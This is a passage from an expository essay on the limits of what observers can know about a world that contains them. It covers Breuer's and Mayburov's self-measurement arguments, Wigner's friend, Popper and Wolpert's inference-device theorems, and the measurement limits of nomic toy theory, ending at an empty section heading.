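However, M describes a long series of runs. In any single run of M, the observer is in either O₁ or O₂, whereas in Ψ₊ the observer is in the half-and-half state every time. The observer's state therefore differs between the two cases in each run, and Breuer's theorem applies only when that state is the same in both. According to Mayburov, Breuer concluded that an observer could distinguish the two cases in a single run, and therefore would not observe a collapse, the apparent jump from a superposition to a single result.

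Mayburov initially agreed that the observer could distinguish them, and argued that it could also do so in a long series by considering the runs one at a time. To account for collapse, he proposed adding to quantum mechanics a separate random outcome for each observer. The usual quantum state would continue to evolve as before.

By 2008 he had changed his mind. A difference between two states of the observer matters, Mayburov now argued, only if some measurement of the observer could reveal it. Suppose that G is such a measurement and always gives the value g in the entangled state. Then

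a₁|up⟩G|O₁⟩ + a₂|down⟩G|O₂⟩ = g(a₁|up⟩|O₁⟩ + a₂|down⟩|O₂⟩)

Comparing the terms with |up⟩ gives G|O₁⟩ = g|O₁⟩, and comparing the terms with |down⟩ gives G|O₂⟩ = g|O₂⟩. Measuring G therefore also gives g when the observer is in O₁ or O₂ alone, so the result cannot distinguish either of these states from the superposition.

The algebra is correct, and it undermines the conclusion that Mayburov attributes to Breuer. An observer cannot distinguish two states of the whole that leave it in the same state, but this does not imply that it can distinguish any two that leave it in different states. Mayburov also concludes that the observer must see one result at random, and that quantum mechanics therefore needs no separate rule for collapse. The algebra does not support this, because it shows that no test on the observer alone is certain to expose a superposition, but not whether the observer has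 a single result. Mayburov acknowledges that a detailed proof of the probabilities is still to come.

Entanglement alone does not determine whether the observer has measured vertical or horizontal spin. Ψ₊ correlates spin up with O₁ and spin down with O₂, but it also correlates spin left and spin right with two other states of the observer. In *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, Evans (2025) discusses Časlav Brukner's theorem that counting both correlations as knowledge leads to a contradiction. The states that would record left and right are themselves superpositions of those that record up and down, so they cannot all be distinct memories. Andrea Di Biagio and Carlo Rovelli replied that a correlation between two quantum systems need not amount to knowledge. On either view, a record requires something that singles out one set of observer states. Decoherence can do this, because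 only some states of a pointer survive constant contact with the surroundings.

### Wigner's friend

In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner published a thought experiment about an observer inside a system that someone else describes. Wigner's friend measures a spin in a sealed laboratory and sees, say, up, while Wigner stays outside. If quantum mechanics applies to the friend as it does to everything else, Wigner should describe the laboratory with an entangled state such as Ψ₊, which contains both results.

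Breuer's corollary explains why the friend cannot check Wigner's description from inside. Wigner could check it by measuring B over many runs, but the measurement may destroy the friend's record. If the laboratory was in the state |up⟩|O₁⟩, measuring B leaves it in Ψ₊ or Ψ₋, and anyone who then reads the record is equally likely to find up or down. *Is the past (and future) there when nobody looks?* (2021) explains that the friend does not reliably remember the earlier result after such a measurement, and cannot even describe this ignorance with a well-behaved probability distribution. According to the University of Vienna, the research behind that announcement also proves that the assumptions which normally let observers calculate the probabilities of their future results from their past experience cannot all hold for Wigner's friend.

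In 2020, Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues published a theorem about whether the friend's result is a fact for everyone. They considered two distant laboratories, each with a friend inside and an experimenter outside. In each run, each outside experimenter either asks the friend for the result or makes a different measurement that undoes the friend's. Quanta Magazine (2020) lists three assumptions behind the theorem: experimenters can choose freely what to measure, no signal travels faster than light, and the results of measurements are objective facts for all observers. Together, these assumptions limit how strongly the two outside experimenters' results can be correlated. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations above this limit, so if it applies to the friends, at least one assumption must be false.

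The theorem of Bong and colleagues is compatible with the friend knowing her own result. It is also compatible with that result being a fact for everyone, since someone could keep objective results and give up one of the other assumptions. Breuer's theorem concerns a joint state that the friend cannot determine, and it holds even in classical worlds, where the correlations that Bong and colleagues studied do not arise. They also observed correlations above the limit in a laboratory, but the "friends" in that experiment were photon paths, which few people would regard as observers.

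If the friend were human, Wigner would have to isolate the laboratory almost perfectly, because even one escaping photon that carried information about the result would destroy the interference he wanted to measure. Steane (2025), in *The Extended Wigner's Friend, Many-and Single-Worlds and Reasoning from Observation*, questions whether physicists may treat a system as isolated when something like a measurement takes place inside it. He also argues that such thought experiments refute every interpretation in which collapse is subjective. If he is right, this counts against Mayburov's proposals, in which collapse happens for the observer inside but not for the one outside.

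The puzzle may not be peculiar to quantum mechanics. Jones and Mueller argued in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2026) that classical thought experiments about duplicating an agent have some of the same implications. Suppose a machine will copy a woman exactly while she sleeps, and one of the two will wake in a red room and the other in a blue room. Before she falls asleep, she asks what colour she will see. A complete physical description of the experiment includes both rooms and both women, but it does not by itself give a probability that *she* will see red.

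Jones and Mueller use the name "Restriction A" for the general difficulty that a physical theory cannot always combine all agents' predictions in a single probability distribution. They find the same difficulty in the Boltzmann brain problem in cosmology, which concerns observers that form by chance fluctuations and have false memories of an ordinary past. This limit differs from Breuer's because his observer would have its answer if it knew the state of the whole, while the woman could know that state exactly and still not know what probability to give to waking in the red room.

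## Questions an observer cannot answer because they concern its own answer

In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a predictor would have trouble predicting itself even if it knew the exact state and the laws of its world. His papers, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, concern a calculating machine that obeys classical physics and is part of the world whose future it calculates. To fully predict its own state at noon, the machine must account for everything it will do before then, including working out and writing down the prediction. Popper compared it to the narrator of the novel *Tristram Shandy*, who takes a year to write about the first day of his life and so falls further behind the longer he writes. According to Takács, Popper also drew on the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements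 it can neither prove nor disprove.

Popper concluded that even classical physics is indeterministic, in the sense that no predictor inside a classical world can predict that world's entire future. Rummens and Cuypers note that he distinguished this from metaphysical determinism, which concerns whether the future is fixed. Takács goes further and argues that determinism contradicts itself. But the three-bit worlds described earlier lack a perfect predictor and still obey deterministic laws without contradiction.

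Popper's argument allows much self-prediction. A machine that will switch itself off at noon and stay off can predict in one sentence its state at every later time. A prediction can also influence its subject and still come true. Suppose a radio station forecasts what share of drivers will take a bridge. If it forecasts 0 per cent, drivers expect an empty road and 90 per cent of them take the bridge. If it forecasts 100 per cent, only 40 per cent do. If the share falls at a constant rate between those two forecasts, a forecast of 60 per cent will lead 60 per cent of drivers to take the bridge.

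The British scientist Donald MacKay claimed in 1960 that a prediction of someone's future cannot allow for the effect of that person learning it. The physicist David Wolpert replied that engineers routinely do this in control theory. He also dismissed parts of Popper's later version of the argument as formally meaningless. But a yes-or-no answer may have no equivalent of the 60 per cent forecast, and Wolpert built an exact theory on this.

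### Setups and conclusions

Wolpert starts with the set U of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Each history u covers the whole of time. A physical quantity, such as the temperature in Paris at noon tomorrow, has a value in every history, so it is a function Γ on U. Wolpert considers only quantities that can take at least two values.

The observer is part of the universe, so functions on U describe it too. The setup function X(u) gives how the observer is set up in history u, including its question, instruments and any data. The conclusion function Y(u) gives its yes-or-no answer. Wolpert calls the pair (X, Y) an inference device and requires that each answer occur in at least one history.

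A device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is a setup x such that in every history with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

To infer the temperature in Paris, for example, a device needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is it 20 degrees?", a setup that does the same for "Is it 21 degrees?", and so on. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with only three histories:

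| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Quantity Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c, and in both the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?". Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where "no" is the right answer to "Is Γ equal to 2?". The device therefore infers Γ, although with setup 2 it can only answer "no". Wolpert's definition is deliberately lenient and counts even answers that are right by accident, so a device that fails this test also fails any stricter one.

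The definition covers observation, prediction and memory because it doesn't mention time. An astronomer chooses a question before an eclipse and answers it afterwards, a forecaster answers before the event, and a historian chooses the question and answers it long after. All three need a setup that guarantees a correct answer. The definition also doesn't limit the device's size. X and Y could depend on every particle in the universe, which would make the whole universe a device.

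Correlation alone is not enough for inference. A rock on the Moon is warm in sunlight and cold in shade, so its warmth could be read as a "yes" to "Is it sunny here?". But no setup makes the rock warm exactly when the answer to "Is it dark here?" is yes.

### A question every device gets wrong

Wolpert's first theorem is that every device has some quantity it cannot infer. The proof takes the device's own answer, Y, as the quantity and "Is your answer no?" as the question. To infer Y, the device would need a setup x such that, in every history with that setup, Y is yes exactly when Y is no. But "yes" is wrong because the answer is then not "no", and "no" is wrong because the answer is then "no". Since every setup occurs in at least one history, no setup meets the requirement.

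A device that could stay silent would avoid the mistake, but it would not have answered the question.

Wolpert also gives a version in which the question seems to be about the future of the universe. Suppose H is the set of all states that the laws of physics would produce at one o'clock from the possible states of the universe at noon in which a computer's display reads "yes". Before noon, someone asks the computer whether the universe will be outside H at one o'clock. If the display reads "yes" at noon, the universe will be inside H, and if it reads "no", the universe will be outside H, so either answer is wrong.

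More time or computing power would not help, and neither would including the correct answer in the computer's program. Suppose the program contains the statement "the correct answer is no". This is true only if the display reads "yes", so displaying "no" would make it false.

This version requires the universe at one o'clock to retain some trace of what the display read at noon. Classical mechanics guarantees this because it never merges two states. If the law merges states, as in Moore's machine, a "yes" and a "no" at noon might lead to the same state at one o'clock. Then no question about that later state would always have the opposite answer to the one displayed. The theorem still holds, because the question can be about the displayed answer itself.

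A simple circuit has the same effect as H. Suppose a lamp is on whenever the computer's display reads "no" and off whenever it reads "yes". The computer cannot correctly answer "Will the lamp be on?", although a second computer across the room could. The second computer has a question of its own that it cannot answer. Building many computers, with a supervisor that passes each question to one able to answer it, does not remove the limit, because the computers and the supervisor together make up one device, and the theorem applies to that device too.

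### Two devices that predict each other

The second theorem concerns two devices whose setups can be chosen independently, meaning that every setup of one occurs with every setup of the other in at least one history. Wolpert calls such devices distinguishable and proves that at most one of them can infer the other's answer.

He illustrates the theorem with a grid of coloured particles, and the same idea works for two people, Alice and Bob. Each row of the grid below is one of Bob's setups and each column one of Alice's. The cells show whether their answers are the same or different:

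| | Alice's setup 1 | Alice's setup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's setup 1 | same | same |
| Bob's setup 2 | different | different |

Bob can infer Alice's answer here. With setup 1 his answer always matches hers, so it is correct for "Is Alice's answer yes?". With setup 2 his answer is always the opposite of hers, so it is correct for "Is Alice's answer no?". Alice cannot infer Bob's answer, because she would need one column in which every cell is "same" and another in which every cell is "different", and she has neither.

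No larger grid would let both Alice and Bob infer the other's answer. If Bob can infer Alice's answer, some row contains only "same", and if Alice can infer Bob's, some column contains only "different". In the cell where that row and column cross, the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

This argument fails if a single switch sets up both devices. Suppose one position of the switch makes their answers the same and the other makes them different. Each device then infers the other, because the impossible combination of setups never occurs.

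Three devices in a circle can each infer the next while any two of their setups remain independent. Suppose that each device has one setup that makes its answer match the next device's and one that makes it differ. The answers must differ an even number of times around the circle. If the laws allow only combinations with an even number of "differ" setups, all three devices succeed. Any two devices can still have any pair of setups, but those two setups determine the third. Wolpert proves that such a circle is impossible if all the setups can vary freely together.

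### Universal devices and the halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will halt on that input. Given any program that supposedly could, one can write another that runs this test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts. Wolpert presents his first theorem as the equivalent for inference devices, and both proofs construct a question whose correct answer is the opposite of whatever the program or device answers.

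However, Turing's theorem is about computation. For any finite list of programs, some program gives the right answers by storing them, and an imaginary machine more powerful than any computer could solve the halting problem for all ordinary programs. Wolpert's theorem holds even if the universe has only finitely many possible histories. It also applies to the imaginary machine, because the limit does not come from a lack of computing power.

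A universal computer can run any other computer's programs. Wolpert defines a counterpart for inference devices, called strong inference. One device strongly infers another if, for every setup of the second, the first has setups that force the second into that setup and guarantee that the first is right about the second's answer. The first device can then also infer everything that the second can.

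No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups are not independent. Suppose devices 1 and 2 could, and choose any setup a of device 1. Device 2 must then have a setup b that forces device 1 into a and makes the devices' answers different. Device 1 must also have a setup c that forces device 2 into b and makes the answers the same. In any history where device 1 has setup c, device 2 has setup b, so the answers would have to be both the same and different.

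Wolpert defines a universal device as one that strongly infers every other device on some list and infers every quantity on it. There can be at most one, a result Wolpert jokingly calls a "monotheism theorem". The list must also omit the device's own answer, so even a universal device cannot infer everything.

A universal device could not be an ordinary machine that persists through time. Wolpert counts a computer today and the same computer tomorrow as two devices that are copies of each other. A device needs at least 2n setups to strongly infer a device with n setups, because for each of those n setups it needs one setup that makes the two devices' answers match and another that makes them differ. So no finite device can strongly infer a copy of itself, including the copy that will exist tomorrow.

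By contrast, any universal computer can simulate any other by working from a description of it. A device that strongly infers another must put the real device into the chosen setup.

### How often two devices can be right

The theorems so far concern devices that are never wrong. Wolpert allows for error by giving each history a probability and defining a device's accuracy as

ε = (1/n) × Σ_γ max_x E[Y δ_γ | X = x]

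Here n is the number of values Γ can take, Y is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and δ_γ is +1 if Γ = γ and −1 otherwise. The product Y δ_γ is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. E is the average of this product in histories with setup x, which is 1 if the device is always right and 0 if it is right half the time. The formula averages E over the questions, using the best setup for each.

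Suppose that two devices have two setups each, and that independent tosses of a fair coin choose them. Wolpert proved in 2007 that their accuracies in inferring each other then satisfy

ε₁ε₂ ≤ 1/4

Both accuracies can be 1/2. This happens, for example, if each device is always right on one question and right half the time on the other, which makes it right 75 per cent of the time overall.

The grid gives a short proof. Let Eᵢⱼ be the average of Y₁Y₂ when device 1 has setup i and device 2 has setup j, so that it is +1 if the answers are always the same and −1 if they are always different. The definition of accuracy gives

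ε₁ = |E₁₁ + E₁₂ − E₂₁ − E₂₂| / 4

ε₂ = |E₁₁ + E₂₁ − E₁₂ − E₂₂| / 4

The sum ε₁ + ε₂ is half of |E₁₁ − E₂₂| or half of |E₁₂ − E₂₁|, whichever is larger. Neither difference can exceed 2, so ε₁ + ε₂ ≤ 1, and therefore ε₁ε₂ ≤ 1/4. The bound on the sum is more informative because it implies that if one device is always right, the other does no better than guessing.

Wolpert compares his bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which sets a minimum for the product of the spreads of a particle's position and momentum. The resemblance is loose, because Wolpert's bound sets a maximum for the product of two devices' accuracies. The product of their errors can be zero, since one device can be perfect. Wolpert acknowledges that his framework has no measure of distance or time, so it cannot express Heisenberg's principle.

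The 2017 work also shows that both accuracies can be as close to 1 as one likes if every combination of setups is possible but the setups are not statistically independent. In Wolpert's example, one combination occurs almost all the time. The same accuracies are possible with independent setups, unless the coins are fair. Suppose that each device independently uses its first setup 90 per cent of the time, and that the answers match when both use it and differ otherwise. With its first setup, each device matches the other 90 per cent of the time, and with its second it always differs. Two devices that infer each other cannot both be infallible, but here both are right 95 per cent of the time. Both accuracies are therefore 0.9, and their product, 0.81, is exactly what Wolpert's general formula for unequal coins allows.

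### From inference to knowledge

A device can infer the colour of the sky without ever being able to identify it. For each colour, it might have a setup in which it correctly answers that the sky is not that colour. Wolpert's 2017 definition of "physical knowledge" excludes such cases. A device knows that Γ = γ over a set of histories W if it infers Γ and, using the same setups within W, answers "yes" when asked about γ and "no" when asked about any other value. Both theorems also hold for physical knowledge, so every device has a quantity whose value it never knows, and at least one of any two distinguishable devices never knows the other's answer.

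Wolpert intended his definition of knowledge to avoid a defect of the standard one, under which a processor in a network knows everything that follows from its evidence. Under the standard definition, someone who learns the product of two huge prime numbers already knows the two primes, whereas under Wolpert's they might not, because they may be unable to answer questions about the primes.

His example is a thermometer that reports only whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees Celsius. When it reports "yes", anyone reading it can conclude that the temperature is above freezing. But the thermometer may have no setup that answers "Is it above freezing?" correctly in all conditions, since it reports "no" at both five degrees and minus five. In that case, when it reports "yes", it "knows" that the temperature is ten degrees without "knowing" that it is above freezing.

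Wolpert accepts that this sense of knowledge differs from the ordinary one. In this sense, a device can even know that two statements are both true without knowing that the first is true.

### What the theorems put out of reach

The lamp example is hard to reconcile with the view that the first theorem describes a hidden fact. The computer cannot correctly answer "Will the lamp be on?", but if its display reads "yes", anyone who knows about the circuit can conclude that the lamp is off. The display is a record compatible with only one state of the lamp, so it determines that state even though its answer is wrong.

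The same is true of every question the first theorem uses. The correct answer is always the opposite of the device's answer, so the device's own state determines it. The theorem limits what a device can correctly state in a code chosen in advance. Unlike Breuer's theorem, it does not show that there are two possible worlds the observer cannot tell apart.

A computer's memory could also correctly hold "the lamp will be off" while its display reads "yes". If Wolpert then defined the contents of that memory as the device's answer, the device would get a different question wrong. Every device has some question it cannot answer, but it does not follow that there is a question no device can answer.

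Wolpert proves that if there are at least three possible histories, then for any given quantity, some device can infer it. The device in his proof answers "no" to every question and is right because its setup forces the universe into a history where "no" is correct. His definition of inference is lenient enough to count this, which makes this result weaker, although the same leniency strengthens his impossibility theorems. He acknowledges that the limits are often "not relevant", because people usually want to know about particular quantities, not all of them.

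Wolpert claims that Laplace was wrong, even about a universe that ran like a giant clock, though in 2017 he added that this depends on how one reads Laplace. The theorem does not apply to Laplace's demon, which stands outside the universe. It does rule out a demon inside the universe that can answer every question correctly. Wolpert's proof does not settle the dispute over devices that do the opposite of what a predictor announces, since both sides can accept it. It also gives no reason to think that eclipses or next week's rain cannot be predicted.

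The second theorem has more practical uses, because people often want to know what another predictor will answer. Two trading firms might each use a computer to predict whether the other's computer will recommend buying a share. If the firms can set up their computers independently, at least one computer has no setup that guarantees a correct prediction. The theorem does not determine which one, and both may still be right most of the time.

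One of Wolpert's results relies on counting instead of contradiction. He considers devices whose state specifies both a question and the device's answer to it. If such a device can be set to any of three questions and give either answer to each, it has six possible combinations of question and answer. It would need six questions to cover every combination, but it has only three. Adding questions does not help, because each one adds two combinations, so a device with six questions would have twelve.

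## What physical interaction lets an observer learn in a deterministic world

Wolpert's theorems hold whatever the laws of physics are, so they don't explain how an observer acquires a record or what making the record does to the object. Fankhauser and colleagues studied both in a simple world of classical particles, which they named nomic toy theory ("nomic" means lawlike). Every particle always has an exact position and momentum, the law is deterministic, and the observer is made of the same kind of particles as everything else. In 2024, they proved that such an observer can learn at most half of the numbers that make up an object's state. In an August 2026 extension, the same three researchers (Gonda and colleagues) showed that this limit depends heavily on what the observer initially knows about its own state.

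### Particles and brackets

A particle moving along a line has a position q and a momentum p, so the state of n particles is a list of 2n numbers. These may be real numbers or, to keep examples small, whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 3, the only numbers are 0, 1 and 2, and arithmetic wraps around, so 2 + 2 = 1 and 0 − 1 = 2. One particle has nine possible states, and two particles have 81.

A variable is any property that depends on the state. The important ones here are linear, such as q, p or q + 2p. Any two linear variables have a Poisson bracket, a number that physicists use throughout classical mechanics. For the variables a = αq + βp and b = γq + δp of a single particle, it is

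{a, b} = αδ − βγ

For several particles, the bracket is the sum of this number over all the particles. The position and momentum of the same particle have bracket 1, and swapping their order gives −1. Variables that belong to different particles have bracket 0.

An interaction in nomic toy theory must make each final value a sum of multiples of the initial values, and it must preserve brackets. For example, a particle's final position and momentum, written as formulas in the initial values, must again have bracket 1. All of classical mechanics preserves brackets, but only some of it is linear in this way, such as the motion of free particles or of particles joined by ideal springs. An observer may also discard particles, which means ignoring them from then on.

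A Poisson variable is a list of linear variables in which every pair has bracket 0. If the matrix Z has these variables as its rows, and Ω is the matrix of brackets between all the positions and momenta, the condition is ZΩZᵀ = 0. The positions of any number of particles form a Poisson variable. So do the difference between two particles' positions, q₁ − q₂, and the sum of their momenta, p₁ + p₂, because the two particles contribute 1 and −1 to the bracket. The position and momentum of the same particle do not form one. A Poisson variable can contain at most n independent numbers, half of the 2n in the state.

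### Records and ready states

The model describes an observer by its record and its starting state. The record is the value of one of the observer's linear variables, called the manifest variable. A partial record is a Poisson variable with n numbers, the most it can have. The positions of all the observer's particles are one example, much as the record of a weighing is the pointer's position and not its speed. A complete record is the observer's whole physical state.

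The ready state is the set V of states that the observer's own particles might be in before the interaction, given what the observer can assume about them. With no initial information, V contains every state. Partial initial information fixes the value of a Poisson variable, so that, for example, every position is 0 but the momenta could be anything. Complete initial information leaves only one possible state. In all three cases, the observer starts out knowing V and the law, but nothing about the object.

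### A measurement modulo 3

Let the observer be a single particle with position Q and momentum P, and let its record be its position. Fankhauser and colleagues give this interaction for measuring the position of an object:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Object's position | q | q |
| Object's momentum | p | p − P |
| Observer's position | Q | Q + q |
| Observer's momentum | P | P |

Suppose the observer starts at position 0 with unknown momentum, and the object has position 2 and momentum 1. The observer's position becomes 0 + 2 = 2, so its record determines the object's position. As in the three-bit world, this works only because the observer knew its own starting value.

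Meanwhile, the object's momentum changes from 1 to 1 − P, which is 1, 0 or 2 when P is 0, 1 or 2 respectively. The record is 2 in all three cases, so the observer cannot tell what the object's momentum is now. It also cannot tell what the momentum was before, because p has no effect on the record.

A gentler interaction might seem possible, one that adds q to the observer's position and changes nothing else. But then the observer's final position, Q + q, would have bracket 1 with the object's unchanged momentum, p, whereas variables of different particles must have bracket 0. Subtracting P from the object's momentum repairs this:

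{Q + q, p − P} = {q, p} − {Q, P} = 1 − 1 = 0

Whenever the object pushes the observer, the observer pushes back. If the variables are real numbers, an interaction energy of q × P acting for one unit of time produces exactly the changes in the table.

### Why more measurements do not help

An observer with two particles could try to measure the object's momentum with one and its position with the other. Suppose both particles start at position 0, the first with momentum 2 and the second with momentum 1, and the object again has position 2 and momentum 1. Measuring momentum shifts the object's position by the first particle's momentum, from 2 to 2 + 2 = 1, and the first particle records a momentum of 1. Measuring position then shifts the object's momentum from 1 to 1 − 1 = 0, and the second particle records a position of 1.

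Together, the two records indicate that the object had position 1 and momentum 1. These values are correct for the moment between the two measurements, but not for the start, when the position was 2, or the end, when the momentum was 0. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that measurements in quantum mechanics can also determine two such values for an intermediate moment.

The observer could correct for the disturbance if it knew the momentum of its first particle. But measuring that momentum requires a third particle, whose unknown momentum disturbs the first particle's position. The first particle's starting position is then unknown, so its record no longer determines the object's momentum. Adding a fourth particle would lead to the same problem.

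A short calculation shows why no arrangement of this kind can succeed. Suppose that two of the observer's final positions, R₁ and R₂, are to reveal two variables a₁ and a₂ of the object's initial state. Because the law is linear,

R₁ = a₁ + b₁ and R₂ = a₂ + b₂

where b₁ and b₂ depend only on the observer's starting state. Brackets between the object and the observer are 0, so

{R₁, R₂} = {a₁, a₂} + {b₁, b₂}

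The left side is 0 because R₁ and R₂ are both positions. The observer must subtract b₁ and b₂ to find a₁ and a₂, so if it knows only its starting positions, b₁ and b₂ must not involve its starting momenta. Then {b₁, b₂} is also 0, which leaves {a₁, a₂} = 0. The observer can therefore learn only a Poisson variable. It can learn any Poisson variable by an interaction similar to the one in the table.

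The same equation shows how other observers can avoid this limit. If an observer has a complete record, R₁ and R₂ can be the final position and momentum of the same particle, whose bracket is 1. If it has complete initial information, b₁ and b₂ can include momenta. For example, an observer whose two particles both start with position and momentum 0 can end with the positions Q₁ + q and Q₂ + p − P₁. The bracket of these positions is 0, as the law requires, and since Q₁, Q₂ and P₁ are all 0, the positions equal q and p exactly. This observer has twice as many particles as the object. Its record of positions does not determine its own full state, so this is consistent with Breuer's theorem.

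### Before, after and again

The calculation above concerns retrodiction (inferring the object's state before the measurement). Gonda and colleagues also examine prediction (inferring its state afterwards) and repeatable measurement. A measurement is repeatable if a second observer who makes the same measurement immediately afterwards finds the same values.

In the modulo 3 example, the interaction leaves the object's position unchanged, so the record gives the position both before and after, and a second observer would confirm it. Suppose the interaction also had a final step that made the object's new momentum equal to its old position and its new position equal to minus its disturbed momentum. The record would then give the object's position before the interaction and its momentum afterward. This procedure is not repeatable, because a second observer who repeated it would record something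 different.

An observer without any record learns nothing. For all other combinations, Gonda and colleagues proved the following:

| What the observer learns | Record | No initial information | Partial initial information | Complete initial information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State before (retrodiction) | Partial | Half | Half | Everything |
| State before (retrodiction) | Complete | Everything | Everything | Everything |
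| State after (prediction) | Partial | Nothing | Half | Everything |
| State after (prediction) | Complete | Nothing | Everything | Everything |
| Repeatable values | Partial | Nothing | Half | Everything |
| Repeatable values | Complete | Nothing | Half | Everything |

"Half" means the observer can learn any Poisson variable, and so at most half of the object's independent numbers. "Everything" means that for any object, some observer of that kind could learn its exact state. The 2024 theorem covers only retrodiction with a partial record and partial initial information.

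Observers without initial information can still retrodict an object's state by swapping states with it. If the object has position 2 and momentum 1, the observer has those values after the swap, whatever its own initial state. A complete record then gives the object's entire earlier state. A partial record gives only the position, although the observer could have rotated the object's state first to learn the momentum instead. The swap leaves the object in the observer's old, unknown state, so the observer knows nothing about the object's current state.

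### Prediction needs initial information

Counting states shows why no improvement to the swap would give a prediction. Modulo 3, a one-particle object and a one-particle observer have 81 joint states. An interaction that preserves brackets never merges two joint states, so if all 81 are possible before it, all 81 are possible after it. Every state of the observer then occurs with every state of the object, so even a complete record is no evidence about the object's present state. Gonda and colleagues note that the same is true under any reversible law.

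Moore's experimenter could find a machine's present state without knowing its initial state, but only because different states of the machine led to the same later state. In a reversible world states never merge, so the observer needs some initial information. If the observer knows that it started at position 0, only 27 joint states are possible before the interaction and 27 after, so its state can be correlated with the object's. The observer can retrodict the object's earlier state without this information, because that state and the observer's new record never have to exist at the same time.

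An observer with a complete record and enough particles can predict everything from partial initial information. Suppose that its two particles start at position 0 with unknown momenta P₁ and P₂. One permitted interaction changes the object's position from q to q + P₂ and its momentum from p to p − P₁. It also changes the observer's positions to q + P₂ and p, and leaves the observer's momenta unchanged. The observer's first position now equals the object's position. To get the object's momentum, the observer can read P₁ from its own state and subtract it from its second position. Gonda and colleagues credit the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro with suggesting the general construction.

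For example, if the object starts with position 2 and momentum 1, and P₁ and P₂ are 1 and 2, the object ends with position 1 and momentum 0. Both of the observer's positions are then 1. The first equals the object's final position, and subtracting P₁ from the second gives its final momentum. The observer can still learn the object's state here because it has a record of the disturbance.

An observer with partial initial information can discover an object's exact state after an interaction, but it cannot choose that state in advance. To guarantee that the object ended with position 0 and momentum 0, the interaction would have to make both values depend only on what the observer knew at the start, which was its own positions. Any two formulas that contain only those positions have bracket 0, but the object's final position and momentum must have bracket 1, so no interaction can do this.

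### A complete record is not enough

The two-particle observer can also work out the object's earlier state. Its second position is the object's old momentum, 1, and its first position minus P₂ is the object's old position, 1 − 2 = 2. It therefore knows the object's exact state both before and after the interaction. These states differ, so a second observer who repeated the procedure would retrodict position 1 and momentum 0.

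Gonda and colleagues prove that, whatever the interaction, an observer with only partial initial information can learn no more than a Poisson variable by a repeatable measurement, even if its record is its complete physical state. They call this arguably their most important result. In 2024 they had written that an observer with direct access to its own full state would break this limit, but that is false for repeatable measurements.

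The reason is that a repeatable measurement leaves two copies of what it reveals, one in the object and one in the observer. Suppose that it could reveal both q and p. Afterwards the object's position, q′, would still equal q, and something in the observer's record, R, would equal p. In terms of the starting values,

q′ = q + c and R = p + b

where c and b depend only on the observer's starting state. These equalities must hold whatever the observer's unknown momenta were, so c and b can involve only its starting positions, and {c, b} = 0. That gives {q′, R} = {q, p} = 1. But q′ belongs to the object and R to the observer, so their bracket must be 0. The measurement is therefore impossible, and the same argument excludes any other pair of variables whose bracket is not 0.

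This argument depends on what the observer knew beforehand, but not on how much of its own state it can read. With complete initial information, c and b can include momenta and their bracket can be −1, which removes the contradiction.

Gonda and colleagues describe repeatable measurement as learning about the past and the future at the same time. The two-particle observer does that too, so the theorem must limit only the learning of values that the measurement leaves unchanged. Scientists have good reason to care about such values, because a colleague can check them.

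### Spekkens's toy theory

The physicist Robert Spekkens had already built a theory on the limit that Fankhauser and colleagues derived. He wanted to show that quantum states might describe an observer's incomplete knowledge instead of reality itself. His 2004 paper, *In defense of the epistemic view of quantum states*, starts from the knowledge-balance principle. Under this principle, when an observer knows as much as possible about a system, the amount they know about its actual state must equal the amount they don't know.

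Spekkens's simplest system has four possible states, so two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the actual one. *A consolidating review of Spekkens' toy theory* (2021) explains that an observer with maximal knowledge has the answer to only one of these questions, which narrows the four states to two. There are six possible pairs: {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {1, 4} and {2, 3}. In nomic toy theory, this system is a particle whose position and momentum are each 0 or 1. The six pairs correspond to knowing its position, its momentum or their sum modulo 2, each of which has two possible values. They behave much like the six possible results of measuring an electron's spin along three perpendicular directions, two for each direction.

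According to *The principle of information symmetry constrains the state-space in any physical theory* (2019), the only reproducible measurements of this system that the principle permits are those that divide the four states into two pairs. Such a measurement must disturb the system. Suppose an observer knows that the state is 1 or 2, then measures whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}, and finds {1, 3}. If the measurement changed nothing, the observer would know that the state is 1, which the principle forbids. The measurement must therefore sometimes exchange states 1 and 3. Spekkens's principle requires this disturbance but does not explain what causes it. In nomic toy theory, the cause is the observer's own unknown momentum.

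The principle applies to every part of a system as well as to the whole. With two particles, an observer who knew q₁ and p₁ but nothing about the second particle would know half of what there is to know about the pair, but everything about the first particle, so the principle excludes this case. It allows an observer to know q₁ − q₂ and p₁ + p₂. That observer knows exactly how the particles are related but nothing about either one alone, which resembles entanglement.

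Spekkens later replaced the balance principle with what he called classical complementarity, which permits joint knowledge of two linear variables only if their Poisson bracket is 0. *Quasi-quantization* (2014) notes that the two rules are not equivalent for every number of possible values. Fankhauser and colleagues derived the later rule. If position has an odd number of possible values, this rule reproduces only the stabiliser subtheory, a limited part of quantum mechanics. If position has only two possible values, the rule does not reproduce any part of quantum mechanics exactly.

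The limit on what an observer can learn is derived here rather than postulated, but the derivation has to assume something very similar. It assumes that the observer's ready state leaves at least half of its own variables unspecified, and concludes that the observer can learn at most half of the object's. For repeatable measurements the correspondence is exact: an observer with no initial information learns nothing, one with partial information learns half, and one with complete information learns everything. The theorems explain why an observer that starts with partial information cannot gain more through interaction, but not why it starts with partial information, and Gonda and colleagues acknowledge that their limit depends on this.

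### Where a ready state could come from

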